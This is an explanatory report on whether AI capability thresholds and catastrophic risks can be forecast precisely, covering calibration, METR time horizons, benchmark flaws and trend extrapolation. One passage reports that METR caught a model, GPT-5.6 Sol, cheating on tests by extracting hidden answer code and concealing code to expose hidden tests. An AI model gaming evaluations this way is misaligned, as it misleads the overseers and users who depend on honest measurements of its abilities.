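# Can AI capability thresholds and catastrophic risks be forecast precisely and reliably?

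## What a numerical forecast of AI claims

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability and how likely those systems are to cause particular harms. They survey researchers, run tournaments and prediction markets, extend measured trends, and model inputs to AI development, such as chips and money. The result is usually a year or a percentage. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders use these numbers to decide what to prepare for and how soon.

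Many statements about the future of AI contain no numbers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that experts from over 30 countries advised on, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. That may well be a fair summary of what anyone knows, but it is hard to think of an outcome that would prove it wrong. A forecast that gives a number and a date is more likely to be wrong, but it is also more informative.

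### The parts of a forecast

An invented forecast might read, "There is a 30% chance that a model will complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2027." (A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT.) This forecast gives a target, a date and a probability, and it also needs a rule for deciding whether the target was met.

The target is a capability threshold, a stated level of AI performance whose arrival can be dated. The eight hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task, regardless of how long the AI takes. Researchers call the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate its time horizon. The 80% is also part of the target and is the success rate the AI must reach. The 30% is the forecaster's probability that such an AI will exist by the deadline.

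The date is one point on a curve. The same forecaster might give a 55% chance that the ability arrives by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2031, with some probability that it never arrives. The median is the year in which the curve passes 50%, and headlines that experts "expect" some ability in 2028 are usually based on a median. This forecaster's median is 2028, but she still puts 45% on a later date or never.

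People most easily leave out the rule for deciding whether a forecast came true. Unless it covers which tasks count, who timed the humans, and whether a model counts if a company has built it but not released it, two honest people could look at the same machine in January 2028 and disagree about the result. Forecasting platforms therefore write the rule down in advance, but a written rule can set the bar too low. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a question on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, about whether "human-machine intelligence parity" would arrive before 2040. Over 1,300 forecasters had together put the probability at 96%, but the rule was based on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but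 thought the definition was too watered down to mean much for policy.

Dates from such platforms are also likely to be earlier than dates from surveys that use a broader definition, because a narrower target is easier to hit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked, makes this point.

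### Artificial general intelligence and other moving targets

A few terms come up in almost every forecast. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence. Bengio and colleagues define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced systems of the day, so the models that qualify change as new ones appear. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Many forecasts rely on it because it is easier to measure than ability.

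Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most famous forecasting target, has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues collect eight. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another draws on the psychology of intelligence testing to score each model out of 100, with GPT-4 at 27 and GPT-5 at 57. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world rather than its abilities, and that effect must be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

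These differences can shift the forecast date by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The dates are 69 years apart, though a general reader might think the two phrases mean the same thing. Even specialists can be inconsistent. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines doing most professions about as well as a typical person.

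But people also disagree about more than the meaning of words. The same review finds that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Dates for abilities and probabilities of catastrophe

Forecasts about AI fall into two families, and it makes a great deal of difference which one a number belongs to.

A capability forecast gives a date for when AI will reach a threshold. Many of these dates are within a few years, and if the forecast includes a clear rule for judging the outcome, anyone can then check whether it was right. The eight-hour forecast is an example. Someone who makes fifty such forecasts builds a track record that others can check.

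Catastrophe forecasts give the probability of very large harm, up to human extinction, within a stated period. Both the harm and the period have to be there. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so "a 10% risk from AI" is unfinished until someone adds 10% of what, and by when. A finished example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert there gave 3% to human extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. (Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions.)

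If humanity is alive and well in 2100, neither number will be refuted, because both groups thought survival much more likely than extinction. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A smaller catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would leave people to score the forecasts, but they would learn the answer too late for it to help.

People often move from a forecast of capability to a forecast of catastrophe without noticing the steps in between, as in "AGI by 2030, therefore catastrophe soon after". Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a system with some ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed, and both of these from when it measurably affects society. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both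 be right. A forecast of catastrophe also requires predictions about who will misuse the system or lose control of it and whether the defences will hold, which can't be derived from the date of the threshold.

### Precise, calibrated, useful

Precision is how narrow or finely graded a forecast is, whether or not it is right. "Between March and June 2028" is more precise than "this decade", and 31.4% is more precise than "about a third". Anyone can make a forecast more precise without more evidence, for example by adding a decimal place.

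Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

A forecast can have some of these without the others. For example, four hypothetical forecasters each answer the same hundred questions of the form "Will a model pass this test by the end of the year?", and the answer to forty of them turns out to be yes.

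| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | What happened | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders | 40% on every question | 40 of 100 came true | Yes | No |
| Bea | 93% on fifty, 4% on the other fifty | 20 came true in each fifty | No | No |
| Carlos | 95% on fifty, 45% on the other fifty | 35 of the first fifty, 5 of the second | No | Yes |
| Dina | 70% on fifty, 10% on the other fifty | 35 of the first fifty, 5 of the second | Yes | Yes |

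Bea's forecasts are precise but inaccurate. Her probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, so she seems to know the answers, but she is no better than a coin toss at predicting which events will happen.

Anders is calibrated, but he knows only the base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome within a set of cases. He can't help a funder find out which of the hundred tests to prepare for.

Carlos's probabilities are all too high, but he separates likely events from unlikely ones exactly as well as Dina does. Anyone with his full record could read his 95% as 70% and his 45% as 10%, and recover Dina's forecasts. Anders's and Bea's forecasts can't be corrected this way because they don't contain the information needed to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

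Statisticians use the term "sharpness" for something close to precision. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to scoring software, defines it as how concentrated a forecast is, which can be judged from the forecast alone, before the outcome is known. The guide also repeats the field's working rule that forecasters should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, whereas Bea puts sharpness first.

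Calibration is less clear-cut than the table suggests. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) discusses an "unfocused" forecaster whose every prediction is either too high or too low, with the direction chosen by coin toss. Over many rounds the errors cancel, and the forecaster passes one of the standard tests. The same forecaster fails a stricter test, which compares each forecast separately with the outcomes that follow it. A claim of calibration is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which test was used.

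Allen and colleagues treat "reliable" and "calibrated" as the same thing. For someone who has to act on forecasts, a stricter definition is useful, in which a method is reliable if people can show, over many cases, that its forecasts match outcomes. A person who gives a 2% chance of extinction by 2100 might have the right number, but their method would still not be reliable in this sense because no one can tell whether the number is right. A single outcome also shows little about whether a forecast was good. If the eight-hour model appears in 2027, the forecaster who said 30% has not made a mistake, since things with a 30% probability happen fairly often.

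### What the percentage means

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a probability like this 30% measures, and two of their answers matter here.

On the frequency reading, a probability is how often something happens in a set of cases, called the reference class. This works well for an insurer with records of thousands of drivers, but badly for one-off events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning at all. Any event also belongs to many reference classes, which can have different frequencies. A philosophy professor's chance of living to 80 depends on whether one counts men, non-smokers, or philosophy professors. A forecaster could class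 the eight-hour threshold with "AI milestones that somebody expected within two years" or with "engineering targets that were a few doublings away", and there is no reason to expect the same frequency from both.

On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief, and the classic way to measure it is by betting. A forecaster who says 30% regards 30 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays a dollar if the model arrives by the end of 2027. This reading makes sense for one-off events, and it also constrains the numbers. If she gives 30% to arrival by the end of 2027 but only 20% to arrival by the end of 2028, her forecasts are inconsistent, because a model that arrives by the first date has also arrived by the second. An opponent can sell her the 2027 ticket for 30 cents and buy the 2028 ticket from her for 20. If the model comes by the end of 2027, the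 two payouts cancel. If it comes in 2028, the opponent collects a dollar, and if it hasn't come by the end of 2028, neither ticket pays. The opponent is at least 10 cents ahead in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the standard argument is that rational beliefs should not be open to one.

But a person can obey every rule of probability and still be almost certain of something absurd, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey tied degrees of belief to actual frequencies. He asked how confident a person should be, on seeing a yellow toadstool, that it is unwholesome, and answered that the best degree of belief will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. Calibration applies the same idea to a forecaster. The threshold is crossed only once, but if she has said "30%" about many things,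 we can check how often those things happened. Extinction has no set of similar cases to count, so a degree of belief about it can't be checked in the usual way.

A percentage can also express either of two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty. A radium atom has a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and on the usual understanding of physics, further study of that atom would not improve the figure. The second is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell, a jewel is inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Its position is already fixed, so the one-in-six probability for each bust reflects only ignorance, which breaking open the busts would remove.

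The same probability can reflect chance, ignorance or both. Suppose one person says 50% about a fair coin, and another says 50% about a technical question she has never looked into. Five heads in a row should hardly change the first person's estimate, while an afternoon's reading might move the second's to 5% or 90%. Most of the uncertainty in AI forecasts seems to be ignorance about whether present methods will keep working, what companies have already built in private, and whether the forecaster's own model of progress is wrong (model error). Some of it is closer to chance, such as whether a war interrupts the supply of chips. A reader given only "30%" can't tell how much of the uncertainty is of each kind, or how far the number might move next month.

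### The dispute over using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that probabilities of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to inform policy, though they accept that forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable and meaningful. Defenders of forecasting answer that a government's decisions imply probabilities whether or not it states them. Ramsey observed that every decision is in a sense a bet. If a ministry cares only about money and refuses to spend £1 million on a precaution certain to prevent a £1 billion loss, it is acting as though the loss had a probability below one in a thousand. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vague one that each reader will interpret differently. Other people can at least compare a stated number with what later happens. That works well enough for forecasts of whether AI will complete eight-hour tasks in 2027. Forecasts of extinction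 by 2100 have to be judged indirectly, by the forecaster's record on nearer questions, and much of the disagreement is about whether skill on those questions carries over.

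## Turning a capability into a measurable threshold

Suppose a company releases a model in December 2027 and claims that it completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. A forecaster who gave this a 30% chance now needs to know whether it happened. The answer depends on how the model is tested. Different tests can change the date the threshold is reached by a year or more, even when everyone agrees about what the model did.

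METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, popularised the best-known measure for this purpose, the time horizon. The eight-hour example uses the same units.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that METR times people on most of its tasks, paying skilled professionals to finish as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person can't dominate. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. In March 2026 there were about 230 tasks, which took people from about a second to no more than 30 hours.

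The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, to its successes and failures. METR (2026) set out the formula in a note on its own modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The fit gives *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% time horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

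Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6. With that slope, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 80 hours before its 80% horizon reached eight hours. With a steeper slope of 1, it would need a 50% horizon of 32 hours, which is longer than any task in the March suite. METR could directly measure how often a model solves tasks of around eight hours, but there are few of those, and there would be no data for the half of the curve beyond the 50% horizon.

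The human times don't show how fast the AI works, since AI agents (models that act over many steps, using software tools) are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is also ambiguous. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an 80% success rate might describe either a model that is fairly dependable on every task or one that always succeeds on most and always fails on some, which matters when deciding what work to give it.

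### Noise at the long end

In January 2026, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. The March note shows roughly how much they overstate it.

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so the failures make the whole fit shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Failures on longer tasks can distort the curve too. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got a horizon of 59 minutes although it solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, because it solved none of those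 lasting two to four.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates made without timing anyone fall within a factor of four. The longest times are probably overestimates, since some tasks rank at the top only because of error.

METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in several ways:

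| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

METR considers the noise adjustment very uncertain. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. All these values lie inside METR's published margin of error, which is often a factor of two in each direction. That margin mostly reflects which tasks are in the suite.

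METR also found that its software had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow and overstated the strongest models' horizons. When it removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. If someone had forecast that a model would reach 12 hours, and METR had estimated its horizon at 13, this correction could have changed the forecast from right to wrong.

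Still, a large error in a measured time horizon can shift the forecast date by only a few months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's original plot doubles every four months. At that pace, a 20% correction moves a threshold date by less than six weeks, and the gap between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes equals about three months of progress. Errors of this size hardly matter for judging whether an ability will arrive in 2027 or 2035, but they matter a lot for a forecast that names the quarter.

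### One model, three horizons

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

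METR usually counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval, 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and raised the estimate to 71 hours (95% interval, 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting those attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

None of the three scoring rules is obviously right. When a model steals the answer, we don't learn whether it could have done the work. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. At a doubling every four months, 11.3 and 270 hours are about a year and a half apart, so here the scoring rule matters far more than the errors in the curve.

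METR called none of these numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a sensible way to judge one model, but the conclusion isn't evidence that the trend held, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

METR doesn't promise a value for every release, and its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without one. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to show whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

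METR updated its time-horizon work on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that the new plot includes tasks that are more open-ended and far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

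### Test tasks and real work

Longer tasks would not resolve doubts about what the tasks represent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and objects that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its peers. METR describes its testers as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from the world's top 100 universities. They may well be faster than a typical programmer, but they are new to each project, and METR thinks they take longer than someone who already knows it. An "eight-hour" task is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer eight hours, and if a forecast doesn't mention this, people could later disagree about what it meant.

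Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The measurement would also be fragile, because if one task in a hundred were broken, even a perfect model would score only 99%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Yet in June METR had put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, even under its strictest treatment of cheating. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice,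 and that the gap is widening.

The comparison is rough, because OpenAI is estimating how often its own agents succeed on its own mix of work, and success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Still, the comparison shows how far apart two honest answers to the eight-hour question could be. By the end of 2027, a model might pass on METR's tasks and fail on OpenAI's, so a forecaster would need to specify in advance which tasks she means.

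### Benchmarks that change under a forecast

Other tests have troubles like METR's. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to test how efficiently a system picks up new skills. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model scored 99.9% on it in one set-up and 62.7% in another. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The higher score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers can't use, and the lower one from the benchmark's neutral Standard harness.

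A neutral harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while a tailored one may be closer to what customers can get out of the product. But on the same day, the forecast "a model will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" came true on one harness and not on the other.

A test's questions can be wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. After finding errors in 42% of all the problems, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in June 2026. If a test's answer key is faulty, even a perfect mathematician may be unable to reach a threshold of 95%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models.

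SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had errors in both directions. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. Interpreting a score on such a test requires knowing the size of both errors.

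Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A benchmark named in a five-year forecast will therefore probably saturate before the forecast period ends.

### Costa's audit of the public record

Fabricio Costa's single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. Costa compiled a record up to 12 August 2026 of 62 AI systems, 12 versioned benchmarks and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections. He then checked whether the record could support the forecasts people make from such data.

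One popular method predicts ability from training compute, which requires data on models whose ability and compute are both known. Costa found seven such models. Companies had not disclosed enough to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose inner workings the developer keeps private), including every closed system from 2026 in his sample. He had compute figures for all 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, but a METR horizon for none of them. A forecast that used compute to predict a horizon, and then the year it would be reached, would rest on seven older models and would have to assume that the closed models of 2026 follow the same trend.

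METR's update log includes several open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the blank column is probably due partly to which systems and which version of METR's suite Costa used. The missing figures from closed companies are harder to explain this way.

Costa also examined whether changing a benchmark's version changes the pace of progress it measures. METR moved from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. Costa took seven models with scores on both versions and fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the scores. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the measured pace of progress unchanged. He got 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so two models that were a factor of 2 apart on the old version would be a factor of 2.3 apart on the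 new one.

This directly affects forecast dates. If a threshold is two doublings away on the new version, a forecaster who uses the old version's doubling time of six months will predict that models reach it in twelve months. If the slope is right, models climb the new scale faster and will reach it in about ten. *METR Time Horizons* observes that METR's estimates of the rate of AI progress rose a lot with the new version, and some of that increase may come from the change in measurement. How much is unclear, because the interval for the slope nearly includes 1 and seven models is a very small sample. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 models in common.

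*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A threshold can still work without equal units, because applying it only requires knowing whether a model is above or below it. Forecasting when a model will reach the threshold also requires estimating how far away it is.

Finally, Costa found that 52 of 71 substantive quantitative events (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks, human timings and a curve-fitting method, so they also share errors. The March correction, for example, lowered recent models' scores together. The 52 results are therefore not independent checks on the trend, even if they fall close to a line. The exact percentage deserves less weight, because Costa chose his systems partly to study compute and METR horizons, which made a large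 share of METR results inevitable.

He leaves open the possibility of forecasting, but wants each forecast to state its benchmark and version, the exact model and test set-up, and how it handles missing data and shared sources. These requirements seem modest, but hardly any headline forecast date would meet them.

### Wording the question

The forecasting website Metaculus runs two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. On 26 July 2026, its forecasters' date was 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second, so a small group with unusual views is unlikely to explain the four-year gap. The questions use different criteria, and the second, harder one includes a robotics threshold. Someone who expects spectacular progress in software but doubts that robots will keep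 up can therefore still give it a late date.

A careful version of the eight-hour forecast might read, "By 31 December 2027, METR will have published an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on Time Horizon 1.1, with cheating counted as failure, for a model on public sale." Two people could agree on whether that had happened. But METR released a new version in November 2026 and may never run another model on 1.1, in which case the forecast would fail however good the models became. Replacing "Time Horizon 1.1" with "METR's current suite" would let the forecast be tested on newer versions, but METR could then change what the threshold means by changing its tasks. The best fix is probably to run a few dozen models on both versions and publish the conversion between them, which costs money and has to be done while the old models are still available.

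## Extending a measured trend to a date

Once a forecaster has defined what counts as reaching a threshold, the simplest way to estimate when AI will reach it is to plot past measurements, draw a line through them and see where the line crosses the threshold. This needs no theory of why AI improves, and anyone who fits the same kind of line to the same data will get the same date, but reasonable people choose different kinds of line.

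### The doubling-time formula

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters usually describe the trend by its doubling time. If the horizon is *H*₀ now and doubles every *d* days, it reaches a target *H* after this many days:

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come, and *d* converts them into days.

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month, about 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. METR's note on Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019. The four-month figure that Newsroom America reported lies between them.

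| Doubling time | Days until a 167-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 | January 2027 |
| Four months | 463 | May 2027 |
| 196.5 days | 746 | February 2028 |

All three rates come from METR's measurements, and the dates are still 13 months apart.

An error in the starting horizon adds or removes the same number of doublings however distant the target. If Opus 4.6 could manage only six hours, for example, reaching any target would take one more doubling. Errors in the doubling time matter more for distant targets because they change the length of every doubling. A horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, is 7.4 doublings away, and its forecast date ranges from November 2027 at the fastest rate to January 2030 at the slowest.

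The same formula can date the threshold from the start of this report, an 80% horizon of eight hours. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the same doubling times should roughly apply. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes is 2.8 doublings short of eight hours, so the trend would reach the threshold in October 2026, January 2027 or August 2027, depending on the doubling time. All three dates fall before the end-of-2027 deadline. A forecaster who gives the threshold only a 30% chance must doubt that the trend will last, or that METR will be able to measure it.

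### What a published interval covers

METR's central estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. Applying the formula to that interval gives a date between March and October 2027 for the working-month horizon. The table's January 2027 and February 2028 dates both fall outside that range.

These results are compatible because METR's intervals don't account for uncertainty about whether 2023 is the right year to start. METR makes the intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, then refitting everything, so they show how much the result might have changed with different tasks of the same kind. METR publishes no interval for the 89-day figure.

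The start year matters because growth has not been steady. A fit from 2019 has more data but assumes that progress since GPT-2 is a good guide to progress in 2027. A fit from 2024 avoids that assumption but includes so few models that a burst of progress can look like a trend. Rates calculated from individual models are even less reliable. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) notes that the 80% horizon had reached three hours by April 2026. Compared with Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February, that implies a doubling about every six weeks, but two models are too few to justify extending that rate to 2028.

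Recent data support the later start. METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed horizons doubling every seven months, which would multiply them by about 2.4 in nine months. Writing for METR in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors put the actual increase over that length of time at about sixfold.

Changing the tasks also changed the slope of the trend. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's older task suite and 131 days on the newer one. The newer suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The change in doubling time moves the projected date for a time horizon of one working month by more than four months.

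METR also calculates its intervals as if the human time for each task were exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

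The reanalysis is more reassuring about the pace of progress than about dates. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months at METR's fastest and slowest rates. The slope itself could also be wrong if METR's testers were stronger on the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis could not test.

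| Source of error | Does METR's interval cover it? | Effect on the working-month date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks METR happened to use, and luck in the attempts | Yes | March to October 2027, fitting from 2023 |
| Choice of success curve for each model | No | About two to four months |
| A shared error of 2.3 times in the human times | No | About four to eight months, either way |
| Start year | No | January 2027 to February 2028 |
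| A bend in the trend, or an end to it | No | No agreed limit |

The second row uses a comparison by METR, in which reasonable curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

The trend on METR's tasks may also not hold for real work. Naam argues that the length of real task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks means a 50% horizon of about three hours on such work, that horizon must double 5.8 times to reach a working month. At METR's fastest and slowest rates, it would do so between early 2028 and late 2029, but Naam's evidence suggests that even those rates may be too fast.

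### Percentages need a different scale

A percentage score can't keep doubling the way a time horizon can, because it can't pass 100%. As models improve, benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the flat beginning will predict a date far too late.

The usual remedy is to convert the score *p* into its logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

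$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Steady progress on the logit scale gives an S-shaped curve of percentages. Suppose that models score 2% on a new test in January and 4% in July. A straight line through the percentages rises two points every half-year and reaches 50% eleven and a half years after July, while a straight line on the logit scale gets there in a little over two years.

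Todd blames some of his own forecasting errors on this mistake. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. It had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Near the top, a straight line drawn through the steep middle of the curve makes the opposite error and predicts saturation too early.

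A logit transform works properly only if the forecaster knows the test's floor and ceiling. Guessing on a four-option exam gives 25% on average, so a model that scores 25% has shown no ability beyond guessing. Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling, and the forecaster could mistake that limit for a slowdown in AI progress. One fix is to rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score as one.

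The choice of scale can determine whether two tests appear to show the same pace of progress. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a logit scale the slope between the two was 0.976, so differences between models were nearly the same size on both tests. The slope was 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. Costa doesn't think the logit is correct just because scores are limited to 0–100%, and six models are too few to show which scale is. A forecaster who reports a trend in percentages should therefore say which scale produced it.

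### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks saturate so quickly, no single test supports a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests. The idea extends the logit scale to a whole collection of tests. For a companion index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply success depends on the gap between them. Models evaluated on different tests can then be placed on one scale, as long as the tests have enough models in common. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150 sets the units of the main index.

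Epoch AI analysed 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted both a single line and two connected lines to the best score available at each moment. The two connected lines fitted better, with the bend at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

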